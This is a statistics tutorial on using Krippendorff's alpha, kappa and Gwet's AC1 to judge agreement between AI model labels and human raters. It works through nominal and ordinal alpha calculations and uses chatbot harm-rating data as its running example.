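# Using Krippendorff's alpha to judge model-human agreement when the human labels are unreliable

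## What alpha measures and why unreliable labels are a problem

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much people who label the same items agree with one another, beyond what chance alone would produce. Social scientists have used it for decades to check hand-labelled data, and people who test AI models now use it to compare a model's labels with human ones. The comparison is hard to interpret when the humans barely agree among themselves.

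Suppose a company wants to know which of its chatbot's replies are harmful. It shows each reply, or item, to a panel of five raters, who each answer yes or no. The raters are crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. When a reply insults the user, all five say yes. When a reply explains, at a user's request, how many sleeping pills are too many, three say yes and two say no, which is called a 3-2 split. The company keeps the answer that most raters gave, the majority label, and then has a language model label the same replies. The model matches the majority label on 70% of them, and the company has to decide whether the model is any good.

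In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 raters in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". Disagreement stayed high even with that many raters per conversation, and the researchers point out that most labelling projects use only three to five.

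Disagreement matters because it makes the majority label depend partly on who happened to be on the panel. If 60% of all the crowdworkers the company could have hired would call the sleeping pills reply harmful, a random panel of five will have a "harmful" majority about 68% of the time. The majority labels of two separate panels will match only about 57% of the time. So if the model labels the reply "not harmful" and the majority label is "harmful", we can't conclude much about the model, because another five people with the same instructions could easily have agreed with it.

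Reliability is the degree to which a second set of raters would reproduce the labels. Researchers rarely collect a second set, so they infer reliability from how well their existing raters agree. For this inference to hold, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that raters work independently, follow the same instructions and be ordinary enough that others like them can be found. If raters can see each other's answers, they will agree more, but a new set of raters will be no more likely to reproduce their labels.

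### Why percentage agreement misleads

The obvious measure of agreement, how often two raters give the same label, works badly when one label is much more common than the other, as is normal with harmful content.

Suppose two careful raters check 100 replies for harm, and nearly all of the replies are harmless. Each rater marks five replies as harmful, but they pick a different five. They agree on 90 of the 100 replies, even though there is no reply that both marked as harmful. A third rater who marks every reply as harmless without reading any of them would agree with each of the first two on 95 replies, which is more than the first two agree with each other.

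*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives a more extreme example from biology. In a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, only about 200 belong to passages that report the renaming of a gene. Two raters could each mark 200 words and symbols, with no overlap, and still agree on 98% of the text.

Percentage agreement also lacks a meaningful zero point, a problem Hayes and Krippendorff raise. Two raters who flip coins to choose between two labels will match half the time, and two who pick at random among four labels will match a quarter of the time. An agreement of 50% is therefore no evidence of skill on the first task but some evidence on the second, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. An agreement of 0% would mean that the raters differed on every item, which almost never happens when raters work independently.

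### Observed and expected disagreement

Alpha fixes the zero by putting the raters' disagreement next to the disagreement that random pairing would give. It has two ingredients.

Observed disagreement (Do) is the average difference between labels given to the same item. With yes/no labels, a matching pair counts as 0 and a mismatched pair as 1. Five raters form ten pairs. A 3-2 split gives six mismatched pairs, so the disagreement on that item is 0.6. A 4-1 split gives four, so the disagreement is 0.4, and a unanimous panel gives none.

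Expected disagreement (De) is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of which rater gave them or which reply they describe. With yes/no labels, if half are "yes", the two will differ about half the time. If only 5% are "yes", they will differ about 9.5% of the time, because most pairs are two "no"s.

Alpha is then

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Two pairs of raters with the same raw agreement can have very different alphas. The two raters who agreed on 90% of replies have an observed disagreement of 0.10 and an expected disagreement of about 0.095, so their alpha is about −0.05, which is no better than chance. Suppose another pair also agrees on 90 of 100 replies, but each rater calls half the replies harmful. Their observed disagreement is again 0.10, but their expected disagreement is about 0.50, so their alpha is about 0.80. The next section goes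 through the arithmetic.

The same thing happens with real raters. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves, working independently with the same instructions. Pairs of them agreed on whether a text concerned fiscal policy 88.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.734. For a concept called "Western dysfunction", they agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was 0.392. These figures imply that expected disagreement was about 0.45 for fiscal policy and 0.19 for Western dysfunction, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Alpha was low for Western dysfunction because the observed disagreement, 0.113, was more than half of what chance would produce.

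### What 1, 0 and a negative value mean

An alpha of 1 means that observed disagreement is zero: on every item, all the raters gave the same label.

An alpha of 0 means that observed and expected disagreement are equal, so two labels on the same reply are no more alike than two labels on different replies. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes that this happens when raters cannot tell the items apart, or when they assign labels as if drawing them at random from the overall pool. Raters can still match on many items when alpha is near 0. In Krippendorff's example, two observers match on six items out of ten, and alpha is 0.095.

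A negative alpha means that raters differ more on the same item than random pairs of labels do. Krippendorff gives two possible sources, systematic disagreement and sampling error. Disagreement is systematic when, for example, one rater misreads the question and says "yes" to mean "yes, this is safe". On an evenly mixed set of replies, two raters who are opposed like this on every item will get an alpha close to −1. Sampling error can produce a negative alpha when the true value is around zero, because some samples will land a little below it.

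Published descriptions of negative alpha values often leave out sampling error as a cause. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares language models with human raters, describes negative values simply as systematic disagreement. But the −0.022 that Nakamura and colleagues got when they labelled texts for emotive rhetoric may not reflect any systematic pattern. A value that close to zero, from 100 texts, is about what three people with no shared idea of "emotive" would produce.

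Alpha is undefined when every label is the same, because the expected disagreement is then zero and the formula divides by it. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two humans and a language model checked a chatbot's interview questions for antisocial or impolite behaviour, and none of them found any. Raw agreement was perfect, but alpha could not be calculated.

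Alpha can be close to zero even when labels almost always agree, if nearly all of them fall in the same category. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the safety of chatbot answers in English and in five translations, then measured how well each model agreed with itself across the languages. One question was whether an answer to a request for advice or a decision, in areas such as finance, amounted to a refusal. On that question, two of the models each gave the same label 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00.

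The alpha of zero is partly unfair to the models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that very lopsided labels can lower alpha even when judges often agree, so they report the raw percentage agreement next to it, which seems like the right habit. But the zero also reflects a real gap in the data, which contained almost no refusals, so the labels provide no evidence about whether these models can recognise one consistently. The remedy is to collect more refusals, since changing the statistic won't supply the missing evidence.

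### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Suppose some of the chatbot's replies are friendly and well written but recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. The five crowdworkers, who have no medical training, all label every one of these replies harmless and correctly flag every insult. Alpha is 1, and another panel of laypeople would probably give the same labels, but the labels on the painkiller replies are wrong. A model scored against these labels would lose points for correctly calling the painkiller replies harmful, and could get a perfect score only by repeating the raters' mistake.

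This is why Artstein calls reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct labels. Testing correctness requires evidence from outside the panel. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the agreement measures in a text-analysis program, Krippendorff uses "accuracy" only for a match with a trusted standard, and treats accuracy as stronger evidence than agreement among raters. Trusted standards are rarely available, and anyone who had one for the whole dataset wouldn't need raters.

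Crowd labels can differ a lot from expert labels. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label on their 350 conversations with a trust and safety specialist's label, which five other experts had verified. The two labels differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. Each conversation had over a hundred raters, so chance differences in who rated them can't explain much of such a one-sided gap. The crowd wasn't necessarily wrong each time, though, because the experts write the rating guidelines and may have had a stricter idea of "unsafe".

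Medicine is a cleaner test because a nurse plausibly does know better than crowdworkers. In *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (2022), crowdworkers and an Advanced Nurse Practitioner labelled medical questions and chatbot answers by seriousness and risk. Individual crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with the nurse on whether a question was medical, but alpha between them and the nurse was under 0.5 on everything else. Pooling the crowdworkers' labels brought them much closer to the nurse's, so a good part of the gap was individual noise.

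Some scholars doubt even the "necessary" half of Artstein's formula. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* argues that certain texts are inherently ambiguous, and that when raters split over such a text, the split reflects a true property of it. On this view, the 3-2 split over the sleeping pills might be the correct result, and a panel trained to agree unanimously would describe the reply less accurately. The argument seems right about some items. But alpha uses only the labels, so it can't distinguish a split over a borderline reply from one caused by two inattentive raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor-quality work before their analysis, and they still list separating sincere disagreement from noise as an unsolved problem.

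### Whether the humans agree, and whether the model agrees with them

Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, the systematic labelling of material such as newspaper articles or speeches. It was meant to help researchers decide whether they could trust the labelled data enough to draw conclusions from it. Researchers later began using it to score models. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), for instance, computes alpha between each model and a human reference label, then sorts the models using the cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 from content analysis.

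Human-human alpha measures agreement among the human raters, which bears on whether their labels are reproducible. Model-human alpha measures agreement between the model's labels and human labels, which bears on whether the model labels as these humans do. Model-human alpha is very hard to interpret without human-human alpha. In the seven studies where Nakamura and colleagues agreed least with one another, their human-human alpha averaged 0.28. All but the oldest of the 13 models they tested had a model-human alpha between 0.29 and 0.44 with the same three people. A model-human alpha of 0.3 looks like failure on its own, but in these studies the humans agreed with one another about as little.

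Alpha also doesn't show why a model's label differs from a human's. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the instructions may allow both answers. High human-human alpha makes the third explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out the second, as the painkiller replies show.

Some studies combine both comparisons in one number. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* adds the model to the group of human raters and computes alpha over all of them. With the company's five crowdworkers, adding the model raises the number of label pairs per reply from ten to fifteen, and only five of the fifteen involve the model. The other ten compare crowdworkers with one another, so if the crowdworkers often split 3-2, this alpha can be low even when the model always matches the majority label.

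## Computing nominal alpha step by step

Nominal alpha is for labels that are only names, such as "insult", "spam" and "medical advice". It treats any two different labels as equally different, and it also works for yes/no labels. Labels with an order, such as severity ratings from 1 to 5, usually need another measure of distance, which the next section covers.

Krippendorff works through a small dataset that has most of the complications of real crowdsourced data. Four raters, A to D, sort 12 items into five categories, and some labels are missing. The categories are identified by numbers that serve only as names.

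| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Rater C | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Rater D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Labels (m) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

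Seven of the 48 cells are empty, which leaves 41 labels. Items 2 and 8 have 3-1 splits, and on item 6 all four raters chose different categories. On every other item with at least two labels, the raters were unanimous.

### Building the coincidence matrix

The calculation starts with pairs of labels on the same item. Every pair counts in both directions, so when A assigns 2 and C assigns 3, that makes one 2–3 pair and one 3–2 pair. An item with m labels has m × (m − 1) pairs. Item 2 has twelve pairs, of which six are 2–2, three are 2–3 and three are 3–2.

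Each pair then gets a weight of 1/(m − 1), so that every label counts once. With this weight, an item with four labels contributes a total of 4 and an item with two labels contributes 2. Without it, they would contribute 12 and 2. On item 2 the weight is 1/3, so the item adds 2 to the 2–2 cell and 1 each to the 2–3 and 3–2 cells. Item 6 has twelve mismatched pairs and adds 1/3 to each of twelve cells. Item 1 has three matching labels, which make six 1–1 pairs with a weight of 1/2, so it adds 3 to the 1–1 cell.

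Adding up all the items gives the coincidence matrix, a table of how often each category turned up alongside each other category on the same item:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

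In the coincidence matrix, matches are on the diagonal and mismatches are in the other cells. Each row total should equal the number of times raters used that category, so checking the totals helps catch mistakes.

Raters used category 3 eleven times, but its total in the matrix is ten because B's label on item 12 has no partner. A single label forms 1 × 0 = 0 pairs and gives no evidence about agreement, so it doesn't count toward the totals. The other category totals match a plain count, and n, the number of labels that have a partner, is 40.

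This matters more in crowdsourced data than here. If the company from the previous section collects five labels each for 200 replies and one label each for another 5,000, alpha measures agreement on the 200. The result applies to the other 5,000 only if the 200 resemble them, which is why Hayes and Krippendorff want the items in a reliability test to be a random sample, or close to one.

### From the matrix to 0.743

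The cells off the diagonal add up to 8, so observed disagreement is 8/40, or 0.20.

For expected disagreement, imagine putting all 40 labels in a bag and drawing two. The chance that both are 1s is (9 × 8)/(40 × 39), since after the first 1 there are eight left among 39 labels. The same sum for all five categories gives

(9×8 + 13×12 + 10×9 + 5×4 + 3×2) / (40×39) = 344/1,560

This is the chance of a match. The chance of a mismatch, which is expected disagreement, is 1,216/1,560, or 0.779. So

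alpha = 1 − 0.200/0.779 = 0.743

The formula uses n − 1 because a label can't be paired with itself. If you put the first label back before drawing the second, you would sometimes draw it again, which always counts as a match and so understates chance disagreement. Without this correction, expected disagreement would be 0.760 and alpha 0.737. The difference is small with 40 labels and negligible with thousands, but it can be large in tiny samples. In Krippendorff's ten-item example from the previous section, alpha is 0.095 with the correction and 0.048 without it.

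You can also compute alpha without the matrix. For each item, you count each mismatched pair of labels once and divide the count by m − 1. Items 2 and 8 give 3/3 = 1 each and item 6 gives 6/3 = 2, for a total of 4. You then multiply the totals of every two different categories (9×13, 9×10 and so on) and add the products, which gives 608. Alpha is 1 − 39 × 4/608 = 0.743, as before. A spreadsheet with one row per item and one column per category is enough, because alpha doesn't depend on which rater gave which label.

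With two raters and yes/no labels, the shortcut becomes very simple:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × (items on which they differ) / (number of yeses × number of noes)

### How alpha differs from Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Many papers report a kappa instead. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa also compare agreement with chance, but they define chance a little differently.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. If one says "yes" 30% of the time and the other 40%, chance agreement on "yes" is 0.3 × 0.4. Alpha calculates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. The two results usually differ little. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example with those percentages, in which two raters agree on 70 of 100 utterances. Kappa is 0.348 and alpha is 0.344.

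Cohen's kappa and alpha can differ noticeably when one rater is much stricter than the other. Suppose one rater marks 50 of 100 replies as harmful and another marks only 10, all of them among the first rater's 50. They agree on 60 replies. Kappa is 0.20 and alpha is 0.05. Kappa is higher because it measures agreement beyond what a strict and a lenient rater would reach by chance, while alpha counts the difference in strictness as disagreement.

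Hayes and Krippendorff think this makes kappa unfit for measuring reliability, since a systematic difference between raters is evidence that the labels are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio are less strict and say the choice depends on whether you care about chance agreement between these particular raters or between any two raters. For crowdsourced labels it is nearly always any two raters, because a new panel would contain different people. Cohen's kappa also needs two raters who have labelled the same items, and a crowdworker who labelled six replies and left provides too little data to estimate their labelling habits.

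Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters and pools everyone's labels, as alpha does. Despite its name, it isn't an extension of Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio trace it to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and say the name has caused a lot of confusion in later papers. On complete data, it differs from nominal alpha only by the n − 1 correction, which makes alpha higher by (1 − Fleiss' kappa)/n. With five raters and 1,000 replies, n is 5,000 and the difference is about 0.0002 at most, too small to matter when choosing which one to report.

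Fleiss' kappa in its standard form requires the same number of labels on every item, so people who use it often drop items with missing labels. In Krippendorff's dataset this would remove items 1, 10, 11 and 12, and with them every use of category 5. Fleiss' kappa on the remaining eight items is 0.64, compared with an alpha of 0.743 on the full data. The labels on the incomplete items happened to be unanimous, so dropping them lowered the measured agreement.

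Alpha can use items with missing labels, but it can't correct for why the labels are missing. If crowdworkers skip the replies they find hard, the remaining labels will agree more than a full set would have. If the company buys a third label only when the first two differ, alpha will come out too high. A yes/no item that splits 2-1 adds the same disagreement to the sum as one that splits 1-1, but it has an extra label, so the average disagreement falls. If the first two labels differ on 20 of 100 replies, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, the third labels would raise alpha from 0.60 to 0.64.

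### What rare labels do to alpha

Suppose two raters check 100 replies, and each marks two of them as harmful. If they pick different replies, they disagree on four replies and agree on 96%. There are 200 labels, 4 of them "yes" and 196 "no", so alpha is 1 − 199 × 4/(4 × 196), or about −0.02. If they pick one reply in common, they agree on 98% and alpha is about 0.49. If they pick the same two, alpha is 1. These are the only possible values when each rater marks two replies.

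Changing just one of the 200 labels can also shift alpha a lot. If one of the raters who picked different replies changes a "no" to a "yes" on a reply the other marked "yes", alpha rises from −0.02 to 0.39.

Real data look like this too. In their 2026 study of language model and human labelling, Nakamura and colleagues found four concepts that fewer than 14% of the labels marked as present. On each of them, the three human raters agreed more than 85% of the time while human-human alpha stayed below 0.45. Here they are next to gun control, a concept that was not rare:

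| Concept | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Climate security | 87.3% | 0.431 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.392 |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.382 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.372 |
| Gun control | 72.0% | 0.411 |

The raters agreed far more often on commercial issues than on gun control, but alpha was lower for commercial issues. As in the previous section's example, rare positives make chance agreement very likely, here about 84%. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that with only 100 texts, changing one label can shift alpha dramatically for concepts this rare.

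Model-human comparisons have the same problem. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, the two humans and the language model also checked whether the chatbot had misunderstood people, which it rarely had. The humans agreed with each other on 95.5% of the chatbot's turns, with an alpha of 0.52. The model agreed with the first human on 94.1% of turns, with an alpha of 0.65, and with the second on 94.9%, with an alpha of 0.49. A few turns could account for the whole difference between 0.65 and 0.52, so the higher alpha doesn't show that the model is closer to the first human than the second human is.

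With very rare labels, alpha can fall below zero for the same reason. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had people record what research papers report about their human raters. Alpha was negative for whether papers gave the raters' nation of origin. The researchers attribute this to how few papers did, and say that readers shouldn't take it as real disagreement.

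### When everyone gives the same label

Alpha is undefined when all the labels are the same, as they were for the chatbot in the previous section that never made an antisocial remark. The raters never disagreed, but that doesn't justify reporting alpha as 1, because raters who read every reply carefully would have produced the same labels as raters who clicked "no" every time without reading.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues had this problem with political orientation, which no paper in their human-labelled sample reported for its raters. Agreement was perfect, which they note is hard to interpret.

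If a single label is "yes" and all the others are "no", alpha is defined and equals exactly 0, however many labels there are. Two raters labeling 100 replies would then have 99% raw agreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' result in the previous section, 99.89% agreement with an alpha of 0.00, is about what one or two stray labels would produce.

Undefined values cause trouble when you average alpha over several questions. The Alzheimer's study had seven questions about the chatbot's behaviour, and human-human alpha is defined for only six. Their average is 0.63. Counting the undefined value as 1 raises the average to 0.68, and counting it as 0 lowers it to 0.54. It's sensible to leave it out, say so, and report the raw agreement on that question. Software may make one of these choices without telling you, so it's worth checking.

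### Is alpha unfair to rare labels?

Some statisticians think the low values are a defect. In *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet (2013) argues that a measure of agreement must be high when raters strongly agree in any ordinary sense, and that alpha and both kappas don't meet this requirement when nearly all items belong to one category. People who share this objection usually use Gwet's alternative, AC1.

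AC1 rests on a different idea of chance. Its premise is that raters guess only on some items, and that the mix of labels shows how much guessing went on. If labels are split evenly, there may have been a lot of it. If nearly all of them are "no", there was probably little, so little of the agreement is luck. For yes/no labels, and leaving aside the n − 1 correction, the difference comes down to one term:

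alpha = 1 − Do/De
AC1 = 1 − Do/(1 − De)

When "yes" and "no" are equally common, De is 0.5, and alpha equals AC1. When "yes" is rare, De is close to 0, and the two coefficients can differ widely. For the raters who each marked two different replies, alpha is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.96. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for labels of whether answers were complete, where people said "yes" only 11.8% of the time.

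In simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several kappas did, with yes/no labels and more than two raters. Simulations in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) favoured AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered labels, over alpha and the kappas when items are unevenly spread across categories.

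Krippendorff's reply, which Gwet quotes and calls demagogic, uses the example of a rare disease. Two doctors give the same test to 1,000 people, and each finds one case, but in different people. They agree on 998 of the 1,000 results, yet alpha is −0.0005. Krippendorff thinks an alpha of about zero is correct, because the two doctors never got a positive result for the same person and nobody should treat patients based on such a test.

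Gwet answers that whether a test can detect a rare trait is a separate question that needs a different study and statistics. Gwet also considers the reverse case, where the disease is so common that each doctor finds only one healthy person. If the doctors still agree on 998 people, alpha is again about zero. Gwet takes this as proof that the low value has little to do with the quality of the test. I don't think it is, because these results contain no evidence that the test can pick out a healthy person.

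Gwet seems right that "totally unreliable" is too strong. The study has only two positive results, and a test that repeated half of its positives could easily have produced them by bad luck. Krippendorff's *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) makes the point more carefully, saying that when labels hardly vary, the data carry little information about reliability. It proposes reporting measures of that information alongside alpha, much as researchers report the power of a statistical test.

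Alpha's baseline seems better than AC1's for scoring a model on harmful content. Suppose a human marks 5 of 100 replies as harmful, and the model calls every reply harmless. The model misses all five harmful replies, and its alpha with the human is −0.02, but its AC1 is 0.95.

Another weakness of AC1 is that it depends on how many categories the form offers. If two raters match on 70% of replies and use "yes" and "no" equally often, AC1 is 0.40. If the form had also offered "unsure" and nobody had chosen it, AC1 would be 0.60 on the same labels. Alpha is 0.40 either way. Hayes and Krippendorff reject another coefficient partly because it has the same weakness.

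People who score language models use AC1, often with good reason to be unhappy with kappa. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares a model with humans on whether documents are relevant to a search, and finds that Cohen's kappa falls towards zero in groups of documents with very lopsided labels, while AC1 still varies. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement between language models that pick studies for literature reviews. It also reports the share of relevant studies each model wrongly excluded, which a high AC1 can hide.

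The choice of coefficient sometimes affects model rankings less than one might expect. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six language models with human raters of legal search results and recommend AC2 over alpha for skewed ratings. GPT-4o ranked first on both measures, with an alpha of 0.70 and an AC2 of 0.78, and Mistral ranked second on both. Prometheus2-7B, a small model built for judging, ranked last on both, with an alpha of 0.06 and an AC2 of 0.27. Only the models in the middle changed places.

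A low alpha is not a good reason to replace it with AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance, so AC1 is a different measurement, not a corrected version of the same one. An AC1 of 0.85 also doesn't meet a threshold set for alpha. If the labels are yes/no, the easiest solution is to publish three counts: the items both sides marked "yes", the items both marked "no", and the items they differed on. Readers can then calculate alpha, AC1 and raw agreement, and see whether there were enough positives for any of them to mean much.

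## Computing ordinal alpha and choosing between the two

If the company asks its crowdworkers to rate how harmful each reply is from 1 to 5, nominal alpha counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Ordinal alpha is for ordered labels like these. It uses the same coincidence matrix as nominal alpha and changes only the distance between labels.

With two categories, there is only one distance between the categories, and it cancels out of the formula. Nominal and ordinal alpha are therefore identical for yes/no labels, and the choice between them matters only with three or more categories.

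### The distance between two ranks

To get the distance between two ranks, add up the labels at every rank from one to the other, including both ends. Then subtract half the labels at the two end ranks, and square the result:

distance between ranks c and k = (nc + … + nk − (nc + nk)/2)²

Here nc is the number of labels at rank c. Take Krippendorff's dataset from the previous section, and suppose its five numbers are severity ratings instead of names. The raters used ratings 1 to 5 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times, respectively. For ranks 1 and 3, the sum is 9 + 13 + 10 = 32, and half the combined count of the two end ranks is (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. The distance is therefore (32 − 9.5)² = 22.5² = 506.25.

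The subtraction makes the distance between two labels equal to the gap between their middle places when all the labels are sorted from lowest to highest. Among the 40 labels here, the nine 1s take places 1 to 9, so their middle place is 5, and the ten 3s take places 23 to 32, so their middle place is 27.5. The distance between a 1 and a 3 is therefore 22.5. Ordinal alpha uses this distance instead of the number of points between the labels on the scale.

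These are the gaps before squaring:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 22.5 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | | 11.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 | | | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | | | | 4 |

Next, multiply each squared gap by the matching cell of the coincidence matrix and add up the results:

4/3×11² + 1/3×22.5² + 1/3×30² + 4/3×11.5² + 1/3×19² + 1/3×7.5² = 945.5

Do the same with the products of the label counts (9×13×11², 9×10×22.5² and so on), which gives 199,740. Then

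alpha = 1 − 39 × 945.5/199,740 = 0.815

This is higher than the nominal 0.743, partly because the raters who split 3-1 on items 2 and 8 chose neighbouring ranks.

Unused ranks don't affect ordinal alpha, as Krippendorff shows by adding an empty one. If no rater on a 1–5 scale chooses 4, ordinal alpha treats 3 and 5 as adjacent.

### What the choice changes

Suppose two raters score ten replies from 1 to 5, and compare two possible outcomes:

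- **Set A:** (1,2), (2,1), (2,3), (3,2), (3,4), (4,3), (4,5), (5,4), (1,1), (5,5)
- **Set B:** (1,5), (5,1), (1,1), (5,5), (2,2), (2,2), (3,3), (3,3), (4,4), (4,4)

In Set A the raters match on only two replies but are never more than a point apart. In Set B they match on eight replies and give opposite extremes on the other two. Each value appears four times in each set, so expected disagreement is the same and only observed disagreement differs.

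Nominal alpha is 0.05 for Set A and 0.76 for Set B. Ordinal alpha is 0.81 for Set A and 0.24 for Set B.

Squaring causes much of the reversal. Because every value appears four times, neighbouring ranks are 4 apart and the two ends of the scale are 16 apart. Squared, these distances become 16 and 256, so one disagreement between a 1 and a 5 counts as much as sixteen disagreements between neighbouring ratings. Set A's eight small disagreements therefore add up to 128, while Set B's two large ones add up to 512.

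Without the squaring, both sets would have an alpha of 0.53. Whether Set A or Set B shows better agreement therefore depends on how much worse a four-point disagreement is than a one-point disagreement, and you can't determine that from the statistic.

Unsquared distances also make alpha hard to compare with published values. In *krippendorffsalpha*, Hughes (2021) found that switching to them lowered alpha from 0.84 to 0.61 on 323 pairs of MRI measurements of hip cartilage. Hughes attributes the drop to bias in the unsquared version. But for normally distributed data, a squared alpha of 0.84 corresponds to an unsquared alpha of about 0.60, so the drop doesn't show that the measurements agree less than they seemed to.

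### Which version fits which question

Nominal alpha fits when the exact label matters. If a 2 means the company adds a warning and a 3 means it deletes the reply, then a 2 against a 3 is a disagreement about what to do, even though the numbers are close.

Ordinal alpha fits when people will use the ratings as a scale from less to more, for example to sort replies by severity or to compare the average severity of two chatbots' replies. A model that is often one point off can still be useful for that, but one that sometimes confuses 1 with 5 could badly distort the results.

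Neither version of alpha is right if the company will only need to know whether a reply scored 4 or higher. In that case, it should first turn the ratings into yes/no labels and compute alpha on those. Sets A and B then both have an alpha of 0.60, because in each set the raters disagree on two replies about whether the score is at least 4.

Putting an "unsure" option between "safe" and "unsafe" assumes that an unsure rater thinks the reply is moderately unsafe. Some do, but others are unsure because they didn't understand the reply, and their answer has no place in the order. If the form doesn't separate these two cases, nominal alpha is the safer choice.

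Both versions are quick to compute, and a large gap between them can show how the raters disagree. When ordinal alpha is far higher, as in Set A, the raters roughly agree on which replies are worse but disagree about where one point on the scale ends and the next begins. Better descriptions of each point, or fewer points, would probably help. When nominal alpha is far higher, as in Set B, the raters usually give the same score but occasionally give very different ones. A rater may have read the scale backwards on some items, or a reply may have two very different readings, such as a sincere one and a sarcastic one. There are usually few such items, so someone should read them all.

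### The distances depend on who used which rank

Ordinal distances come from the label counts, so on lopsided data a disagreement between neighboring ratings can count more than one between ratings further apart. Suppose two humans each rate 1,000 replies for severity, and each gives 800 1s, 100 2s, 50 3s, 30 4s and 20 5s. In the pooled labels, the distance between 1 and 2 is 900 and the distance between 2 and 5 is 280. After squaring, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts about ten times as much as one between 2 and 5.

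In ordinal alpha, the distance between two ratings depends on how many labels separate them in rank order. When most labels are 1s, a 1 and a 2 are far apart, while the 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s are close together. But someone checking for harm probably cares much more about a disagreement between a 2 and a 5 than one between a 1 and a 2, so ordinal alpha can be a poor choice for severity ratings when nearly everything is harmless.

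If a model that gives 200 1s, 500 2s, 200 3s, 70 4s and 30 5s replaces one of the humans, the gap in the new pool is 800 between 1 and 2 and 675 between 2 and 5. After squaring, the first disagreement counts only 1.4 times as much as the second. Human-human alpha and model-human alpha therefore use different distances, which may account for part of any difference between them.

One way around this is to calculate the distances once, from all the human labels, and use them for both comparisons. Hughes's R package accepts a user-written distance function, as does the toolkit described in Evalica's *Alpha*. The fixed distances are worth reporting because readers can't reproduce the result without them.

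Taking a subset of the items also changes the distances, including when you separate the items that humans found ambiguous. Nominal alpha has a milder form of this problem, because its expected disagreement depends on the mix of labels. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with human experts on 14 coded items in three groups, notes that this is why the overall alpha isn't an average of the three groups' alphas.

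### Interval alpha and quadratic weighted kappa

Interval alpha uses the squared difference between ratings. The disagreement between a 1 and a 3 is 4, and between a 1 and a 5 it is 16, however often raters used each number. Interval alpha is 0.849 on Krippendorff's dataset. On sets A and B it equals ordinal alpha because every value is equally common.

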